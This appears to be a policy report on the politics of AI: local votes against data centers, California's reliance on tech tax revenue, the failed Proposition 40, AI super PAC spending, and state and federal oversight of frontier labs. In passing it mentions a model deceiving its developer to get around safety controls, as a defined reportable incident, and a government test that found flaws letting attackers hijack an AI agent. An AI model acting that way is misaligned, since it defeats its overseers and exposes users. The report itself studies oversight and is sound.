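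It is harder to tell how data centers affected races between candidates. In Texas, Democrats won a Senate seat and the governorship after their candidates opposed tax breaks for data centers or called for a moratorium. But Governor Abbott had already paused grid approvals, so his race did not clearly pit a supporter of the industry against an opponent. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that statewide campaigns rarely turn on one issue. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it voters could see.

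An analysis by the group Humans First found that Republican counties with data center projects moved away from the party in the midterms, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Republicans lost ground across much of the country, so that result is weak evidence of a data center effect unless similar counties without projects moved less. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found a mixed effect in rural counties.

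### A nuisance, or a say over AI

Some commentators think these votes express more than a dislike of living near noisy data centers. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes growing public anger over the AI boom. If these commentators are right, towns are using the one power they have, over land, to object to a technology that companies elsewhere control.

Most of the survey evidence supports the simpler explanation. Opponents in Gallup's poll most often mentioned water and energy use (18 percent each), followed by pollution (16 percent), according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Most Americans Oppose AI Data Centers In Their Communities, New Poll Shows*. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months while opinions of AI and its regulation barely changed. Frequent users of AI were much less likely than people who never used it to expect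 it to have a negative impact (29 percent compared with 54 percent), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent compared with 64 percent).

These results explain the recent rise better than they explain the high starting level. People can like AI and still want more control over it, and 68 percent of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done too little to regulate it. Opposition was highest, at 70 percent, among adults under 30, who are less likely to own a home that could lose value. The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center* reports that residents' complaints included rising electricity bills and the character of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

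Resentment toward richer places may matter too. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that data centers "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down." Rodríguez-Pose describes similar resentment in declining regions, and people could feel it without having any opinion about AI.

The ballot measures can't settle the matter, because a town has no authority over AI models. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Opponents of AI and opponents of a large warehouse could both have voted for it.

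A survey experiment could test whether people oppose data centers because of their local effects or because they want a say over AI. Researchers would describe a building with the same noise, power use and water use to everyone, but tell half the respondents that it will train AI and the other half that it will store hospital records. If opposition is equal, AI itself matters little. Gallup asked only about data centers for AI and Annenberg asked about new data centers in general, but their results can't be compared directly because the answer options differed. Researchers could also offer compensation, which people worried about bills or wells should accept if it is large enough, but people who want a say over AI should not.

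### Community benefit agreements

In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises local people money, jobs or protections, usually in return for their support. Saline Township's consent judgment is similar, though the board negotiated it under pressure from a lawsuit. Planet Detroit reports that it provides $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for area fire services. Michigan Public reports the pledge as $10 million.

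Even $14 million, about $6,100 per resident, is only 0.2 percent of the project's original $7 billion cost. It is also less than the estimated value of one year of the tax break, though that comparison is rough because the tax break also reduces the revenue of other local authorities.

Payments like these can compensate a town for harm within its borders, but they do nothing for DTE's customers elsewhere, who would share any increase in electricity rates. The judgment also gives residents no influence over OpenAI, which is only a customer of the building's tenant. Because residents weren't parties to the judgment, they may be unable to enforce it if the township board chooses not to.

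A better agreement would include residents in the negotiations and be settled before the zoning vote. It could set noise limits, require measurements of nearby wells before construction, require publication of the terms that protect other electricity customers, and specify penalties. Developers would have more reason to accept such terms where voters can still reject the project. Grove City's measure gives residents that power, and one in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voter approval if a proposed data center costs more than $450 million. In Michigan, a developer who lost such a vote might bring the same claim of exclusionary zoning that Related Digital brought against Saline Township.

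## How AI companies gain influence over the governments that host them

In Saline Township, the pressure on the board came from a lawsuit over one site. California faces a different pressure because much of its revenue rises and falls with the technology industry. To protect jobs and revenue, officials there may hold back from taxing or regulating AI companies. The companies or their owners can also spend money on elections and lobbying, or threaten to leave.

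### Officials who hold back

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Companies decide how much to invest and whom to hire, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials can't order companies to invest, so they offer inducements such as low taxes and light regulation. Companies don't have to ask for these, because a governor who expects a rule to reduce employment in the state may drop it without being lobbied.

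California's tax system gives its officials more to worry about than most. The top 1 percent of households pay 40 to 50 percent of the state's personal income tax, according to the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford University. In 2021, about 8,500 taxpayers with incomes of $10 million or more paid over $30 billion, or about $3.5 million each. Much of their income comes from selling shares and businesses, many of them in technology, so revenue follows the stock market. It rose 55 percent in 2021 and fell nearly 35 percent in 2023, and those two changes almost cancel out:

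1.55 × 0.65 ≈ 1.01

AI now accounts for some of these swings. *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (Webster, 2026) reported in May that a surge in taxes from AI-related companies was hiding a lasting gap between the state's income and its spending. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), the yearly forecast by the legislature's nonpartisan budget analysts, puts a section on stock market risk ahead of the forecast. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, faces a deficit of about $2 billion. It could reach $35 billion a year by 2028-29 if the AI boom ended abruptly in 2027, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026).

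That is about a tenth of the $350 billion budget that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed for 2026-27. Part of the gap would exist without a crash, so this figure isn't AI's share of state revenue. That share is hard to measure because tax returns don't separate AI income from other income. When a Google engineer's shares gain value, for example, some of the gain comes from AI and some from search advertising.

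Even short-term forecasts depend heavily on technology stocks. California's tax collections have run about $1.1 billion a month ahead of projections since April, and Sisney (2026) calculates in *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April* that the state would be about $30 billion ahead by mid-2028 if this continued. The analysts' main scenario puts it only $11 billion ahead. In the week after their forecast, the S&P 500 was still recovering from a fall of nearly 9 percent in five trading days. Stock listings by OpenAI and Anthropic would probably bring in a large one-time increase in tax revenue, because employees could then sell their shares. Officials therefore have good reason to want those employees to live in California when they sell.

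It is much harder to show that economic dependence on AI companies makes officials hold back from regulating them. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures from the developers of the largest models. His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out models by size instead of by how people use them. A year later he signed a narrower law. The veto is consistent with Lindblom's theory that officials avoid policies that could discourage business investment, but Newsom may simply have disagreed with how the bill was written.

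The political scientist David Vogel objected that Lindblom treated business power as constant. American companies lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer safety around 1970, when voters took growth for granted, and did better once the economy weakened. If Vogel is right, California will be most willing to tax and regulate AI companies during a boom and most anxious to please them after a crash, when they pay the least tax.

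### The threat to leave

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of leaving as a form of power. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Their complaints carry more weight when they could really leave.

In 2025, OpenAI came close to threatening to leave California while the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving, though OpenAI denied planning to. When Bonta let the restructuring go ahead in October, the concessions he announced included a commitment by OpenAI to stay. Regulators who count a company's presence as a concession have a reason to be less strict, because the company might leave.

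Proposition 40 was a larger test, though of wealthy owners rather than companies. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West put the measure on the November 2026 ballot after Congress cut federal health funding. It would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of Californians with more than $1 billion, excluding directly held real estate and pensions. Health care would have received 90 percent of the money. Someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million.

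The union tried to keep people from avoiding the tax by leaving the state. The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote and 77 days after the union filed the proposal. At least six billionaires publicly left in those 77 days, according to the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, including Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. These six had about $536 billion, close to 30 percent of the wealth the measure was meant to tax. Supporters of the tax replied that 77 days was too short to change legal residence, which requires moving one's daily life as well as one's mailing address.

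### How much the tax would have raised

Supporters estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion, and Hoover researchers put the figure at about $40 billion. The departures explain less than half of the difference:

5% × $536 billion ≈ $27 billion

The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that favors more spending on services for poorer Californians, attributes most of the gap between the estimates to different assumptions about how many billionaires had cut their ties to the state or would manage to do so. The Hoover figure presumably allows for unannounced departures, and it is based on fewer taxable assets. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions."

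The two sides disagreed even more about what would happen afterward. A billionaire who leaves also stops paying California income tax, and Hoover researchers estimated that this would turn the $40 billion gain into a long-run loss of at least $25 billion. They treated the lost income tax as a payment that grows forever, whose value today is

L / (r − g)

where L is the first year's loss, r is the interest rate used to discount future money, and g is the loss's yearly growth rate. To turn a gain of $40 billion into a loss of $25 billion, the lost income tax must be worth $65 billion today. If r is 3 percentage points above g, that requires a loss of about $2 billion in the first year. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the loss would probably be under $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, the same formula gives $33 billion, and the state comes out $7 billion ahead.

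The formula also assumes that nobody who leaves comes back. The California Budget & Policy Center doubts that a one-time tax would drive people away permanently. It also points out that Page and Brin sold no Alphabet stock and received no dividends or pay from the company in 2019, 2020 or 2023, so they probably paid no income tax on their Google fortunes in those years. The state would lose little income tax if people who pay so little of it left.

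Past tax increases have driven few high earners out of California. After voters raised the top income tax rates in 2012, Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu estimated that an extra 0.8 percent of the affected taxpayers left, about 535 of nearly 67,000. Wealth taxes seem to have a stronger effect. In Spain and Switzerland, where rates differ between regions, a rate one percentage point higher went with 8 to 10 percent fewer people paying the tax.

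The Spanish and Swiss taxes come every year, so multiplying their effect by five, which would suggest that 40 to 50 percent of California's billionaires would leave, overstates the effect of a one-time 5 percent tax. If wealth earns 5 percent a year, paying 5 percent once costs about as much as paying 0.25 percent every year forever (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). By the European estimates, only 2 to 2.5 percent of the billionaires would leave over a tax that size. Those who expected the tax to return would react more strongly. They had some reason to expect this, because the measure allowed the legislature to amend any of its provisions by a two-thirds vote, and the "temporary" income tax increase of 2012 is still in force.

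### Why Proposition 40 failed

LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026) reported that 52 percent of likely voters supported the tax in September. By late October, support had fallen to 46 percent, with 52 percent opposed (Bramwell, *Poll*, 2026). The Associated Press called the result on November 9, when 53.8 percent of the votes counted so far were against the tax.

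Opponents of Prop 40, California's proposed 5% billionaire tax, outspent supporters by about 12 to 1, roughly $389 million to $33 million, according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis cited in Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). The opposition total includes the cost of two rival measures. The Guardian put opposition spending higher, at nearly $425 million. CBS News reported that the campaign broke California's spending records for a tax measure.

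Brin alone gave at least $132 million. Of that, $102 million went from Reno, Nevada, to the main opposing committee, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). The California Budget & Policy Center calculated that Mark Zuckerberg would have owed about $10 billion on a fortune of $200 billion. Brin is richer than Zuckerberg, so his donations came to less than 1.4 percent of his possible bill. In Hirschman's terms, Brin used exit and voice at once. The Hoover Institution notes that billionaires who were sure they had escaped the tax would have had little need to spend so much to defeat it.

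Voters also had reasons to oppose the tax that were unrelated to the advertising. Newsom and both candidates for governor opposed it, as did the California Medical Association, the state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates. Newsom argued that billionaires could leave the state, while the candidates and Planned Parenthood objected that a one-time tax would pay only for certain health programs. Opponents told voters that they would be taxed next, and Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, points out that Californians have long used ballot measures to reject or limit taxes.

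Support for ballot measures often falls as voters hear the case against them, so the drop in the polls doesn't show how much the money mattered. But the result was so close that even a small effect could have been decisive. The September poll found that voters leaning toward the tax also favored both rival measures that could have canceled it, which suggests that many hadn't made up their minds. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

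### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI industry's election spending went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million in races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks.

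Leading the Future supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Republican candidates and one that supports Democrats.

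Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI laboratories. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's aim was to warn other legislators off regulating AI, Lasher's win made the warning less clear.

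In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost. Republicans did badly generally that year, so the money may have helped these candidates without being enough for them to win. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes Democratic victories partly to voter anger over data centers. In October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs had already begun to change tactics because of opposition from both parties. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

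The win rates that such groups publish are a poor guide to whether their money works, because they include races that the groups' candidates were already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and most of what they spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats.

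A super PAC that helps a candidate who would have won anyway may still earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI bills for years. White argues that much of the crypto industry's hold over Congress came from lawmakers' fear of being its next target, and that the losses have weakened that hold. Losses should weaken the AI industry's influence in the same way.

Lobbying costs less than campaign spending and gets less attention. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, less than a quarter of what Leading the Future spent against Bores. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business gets its way most often on technical issues that few voters follow. Many voters follow an election in which data centers are on the ballot, so the industry's losses in November are weak evidence of how it fares when a committee settles the definitions in a bill.

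### Which kind of influence the evidence supports

Campaign money has the weakest record of the three. It worked best in defending existing law, in the fight over Proposition 40, and worst when donors tried to choose who would hold office. Technology donors also did poorly in California's June primary, despite spending tens of millions of dollars in their home state, according to *Tech Bet Big on California* (Smith, 2026).

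Dependence on tax revenue is the best-supported source of influence, but the evidence covers only half of Lindblom's argument. California's budget plainly relies on people who own technology shares. To show that its officials go easier on AI companies as a result, one would have to infer their motives, and they have passed laws that the industry opposed.

Threats to leave get most of their force from a government's dependence on the taxes of those who might go. Newsom's warning that billionaires would move away mattered because California needs their income tax in future years. A state that relied on property taxes would have had less reason to worry. The threat also seems to work long before many people act on it. Six publicly announced departures were enough to give opponents of Proposition 40 a concrete example, even though the best estimates of how many rich people move because of taxes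 are small.

Proposition 40 was about health care and personal fortunes, not AI safety, and its largest opponents made their money in search, payments and venture capital. It shows that wealthy people in a headquarters region can fight off a tax there, but it is weaker evidence that a laboratory could fight off a safety inspection, which would cost its owners far less than 5 percent of their wealth.

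### Whether clustering adds to this influence

A large employer can put pressure on a government without a cluster around it. In 2018, Seattle's city council debated a tax on the city's biggest companies to pay for housing and homeless services. Amazon, by far the city's largest private employer, paused planning for a new tower during the debate. The council passed the tax, at $275 per employee, but repealed it within a month.

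Clustering matters more for a state's budget. Suppose the AI industry pays $20 billion a year in state taxes. If all of it goes to California, it covers nearly 6 percent of a $350 billion budget, enough that any governor will think about it often. If the industry is spread evenly over 50 states, each gets $400 million, and few governors would rewrite a bill to protect that. Lindblom's argument therefore applies more strongly to California when all the companies are there, even if clustering doesn't make any of them larger.

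A strong cluster should weaken a company's threat to leave. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman showed in a 2004 model that a region with such a cluster can tax companies more heavily than its rivals can, because a company that leaves also gives up the benefits of the cluster. California fits this fairly well. Its top income tax rate of 13.3 percent is the highest of any state, and the Bay Area still has most of the money in AI. But if researchers gain less from being near other companies than people once thought, as Jin and colleagues' results suggest, then habit plays a larger part in keeping companies there, and a few prominent departures could persuade more of them to leave than the model implies.

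The protection also depends on who is leaving and how far they have to go. A founder can move to Nevada or Florida while the company and its engineers stay in California, so the cluster is better at keeping laboratories than at keeping their shareholders. A company can also leave a city without leaving the region. After Seattle passed a new payroll tax in 2020, Amazon put much of its growth into nearby Bellevue. San Francisco is in a weaker position than California, since a laboratory that disliked the city's taxes could rent offices in the next county and keep nearly all of its staff.

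AI companies based near each other are not necessarily political allies. Brockman and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, funded opposite sides of the Bores race. Clustering may also weaken the industry in Congress, where California has only two of the 100 senators. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found in 1999 that American industries were more likely to win protection from imports if their sites were close together but spread over many electoral districts. Data centers could give AI companies a presence in more districts than their offices do, but in 2026 they mostly gave local voters a reason to oppose the industry.

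## Whether governments can oversee laboratories in a few places

American regulators supervise more than 4,000 banks, while only about a dozen companies train AI models near the frontier. A government should be able to oversee so few companies if it has legal authority over them, information about what they are doing, staff who understand that information, and a way to enforce its decisions. Having only a few companies to oversee makes authority and information easier to get, but their concentration in one region makes independent staff harder to find, because most people who could inspect a laboratory live near the laboratories and could work for one.

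### Authority without a headquarters

No leading laboratory has its headquarters in Illinois, but Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law requires annual independent audits, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not.

Illinois can regulate companies in San Francisco because people in Illinois use their products. New York does the same through the RAISE Act, whose duties apply to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state (New York State Assembly, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

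The US Supreme Court has let states regulate other products in ways that affect producers elsewhere. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

A state can regulate a laboratory through access to its market only if the laboratory would rather comply than leave. Illinois has less than 4 percent of the American population, so a laboratory could in principle block users there to avoid an audit. Illinois, New York and California together have about 21 percent, which is much harder to give up. The three states' laws are also similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

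Most of the laboratories' staff and documents are in California, so its attorney general can demand records and question witnesses without help from another state's courts. But California has the most to lose if AI companies or their owners leave, because its budget relies on their taxes. Illinois has little tax revenue from AI to protect, which may have made an audit requirement easier to pass.

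| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
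| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Separate maximums for first and later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may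 never see.

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that had raised $5 billion and spent it on training, but sold nothing, would not be a large developer. New York would still require it to report serious incidents, but the law's main penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### Efforts to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with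 "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of this is a statute, and Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law. The campaign may still have had an effect. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a version that mainly requires notices. The lawsuits may not be the whole reason, since legislators had their own doubts about the original law.

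The leading bill in Congress now leaves states more room to regulate AI than an earlier draft did. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft that would have blocked state laws about AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban.

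In November, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would let states keep stricter rules but override weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances. If it passed, someone would have to decide which of two different rules is stricter. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and state laws remain in force for now.

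A single federal regulator could hire more experts than three state offices. But if the industry won it over or a president stopped it from acting, there would be no other regulator to do its job.

### What a government learns only from the companies

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged a faster switch to those standards. The companies plan to finish their own switch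 in the first half of 2027. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports this as a change from "several years out."

The government seems to have learned from two companies about weaknesses its own agencies had missed. That isn't certain, because the NSA employs many mathematicians to look for such weaknesses and rarely publishes what they find. British government cryptographers worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea, and kept it secret until 1997. But the timing of the NSA's warning suggests that it hadn't known. If it had known about the weaknesses for years, it would have had less reason to warn about them just after the companies reported them, unless it was mainly worried that others could now find them too.

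New York's law would probably not have required the companies to report, even if it had been in force. It defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Finding a weakness during a test is none of these. The weakness wouldn't fall under the definition of catastrophic risk either, because that definition covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because it includes help in developing a cyber weapon, though a flaw in an encryption method isn't obviously a weapon.

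Having so few companies probably made the disclosure easier to manage. Two laboratories in one city could agree with one government to keep their methods secret, while an agreement among fifty would have been more likely to leak. But the public has little more than the companies' and the government's word that there is no immediate threat. Outside researchers can't check this without the methods, and few of them have models strong enough to repeat the work.

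Confidentiality limits the state reporting systems in a similar way. Incident reports to New York's office are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary, but with only about a dozen developers, it will be hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing whose it was. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would help officials in other states but not the public.

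### Inspectors and laboratories hire from the same pool

Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories understand what they are building better than regulators do. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, while private AI investment in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Only a small part of the federal money pays for testing frontier models.

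The two best-known public testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was much smaller, with a few dozen staff and, in 2024, up to $10 million from Congress. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026:

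$50 billion / 365 ≈ $137 million a day

At that rate, the British institute's annual budget would pay for about 15 hours of OpenAI's computing, and the American institute's for less than two.

Inspectors can test a model for far less than a laboratory spends to train it. In 2025, staff at the American center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another known technique could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center had access because OpenAI had agreed to provide it, though no federal law required the company to do so. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

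Matching laboratories' pay is a harder problem for governments. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, and US federal pay for specialists is usually limited to just under $200,000. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares that could be worth far more. Someone who chooses public service over a laboratory may therefore give up millions of dollars.

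Both institutes have tried to recruit where the experts are. The British institute announced in 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco, and the American one has advertised jobs there as well as in Washington. People also move between the institutes and the laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. A regulator that hires from the laboratories will know much more about them, but staff who expect to return to a laboratory may be reluctant to antagonize it.

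Universities could supply independent experts, but they lack the compute to reproduce or challenge much of what the laboratories report. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers need enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on them. Cloud credits from a technology firm let a research group do its work, but leave it dependent on a company it may want to criticize.

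### Assessors inside the laboratories

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

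In November, OpenAI described a broader program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have each agreed on a scope of work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can see far more than an outside tester who only sends questions to a finished model, and probably more than most governments do. But unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to inspect banks, they have access only by agreement with the company. A laboratory unhappy with a report could decline to renew the agreement, and assessors know this when they write their reports.

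METR's presence in both companies also shows how few organizations can do the work. Working in both may help METR notice when one laboratory is more careful than the other, but if METR made a mistake or lost its independence, outside scrutiny of both would suffer.

### Evidence on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. There is little direct evidence of capture in frontier AI because its regulators are so new, but there is some evidence from other industries.

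Louisiana's oil industry is a clear case of regulatory capture in an industry cluster. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that federal inspectors at the Lake Charles office had accepted gifts from the offshore drilling companies they inspected. People moved easily between the companies and the agency, and many of those involved had known one another since childhood. The effect of these friendships on inspections is harder to document than the gifts.

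Banking provides a better test because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient. The researchers linked the leniency to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks. The link to local economies matters for California, whose economy depends on the companies it regulates. The findings also support keeping a federal regulator alongside the states.

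Patent examiners seem to favor possible employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have joined. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. AI laboratories are hiring heavily, and an inspector based in San Francisco would have several possible employers nearby.

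The risk that inspectors will leave to work for the laboratories is a reason to set rules on when they can do so, rather than to keep inspectors away. Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal found in 2011 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, and that those companies were less likely to have to correct their accounts. An office near the laboratories could detect and deter more misconduct.

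Oversight may depend more on who pays the inspector than on where the inspector works. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

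The FRONTIER Act would repeat part of Gujarat's original mistake by letting each of the largest developers hire its own verification organization, although the Commerce Department would license these organizations. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. New York avoids the problem for its regulator by making large developers share the costs of the state office, so no company chooses who inspects it. Random assignment would be difficult for AI until there are more than a handful of qualified auditors.

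### Fines and stop orders

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The fines it can seek are small for such large companies. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly near $45 billion a year in May, or about $86,000 a minute:

$1,000,000 / $86,000 ≈ 12 minutes

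The maximum penalty would therefore equal about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue for a first violation and about 35 minutes for a later one. Failing to register carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Under its AI Act, by contrast, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be $1.35 billion.

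Fines this small can still work if companies care about the publicity or about a court finding that they lied. The state laws turn voluntary promises into legal duties, since a large developer in New York must comply with its own published framework. But a developer could write a vague framework that is hard to violate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

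None of the three state laws creates a way to halt a dangerous model quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge an order at a hearing, where the secretary would have the burden of proof, and then in federal court in Washington. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. That is about 8 percent of what Anthropic earned per day in May, so the threat of criminal charges for willful violations may matter more.

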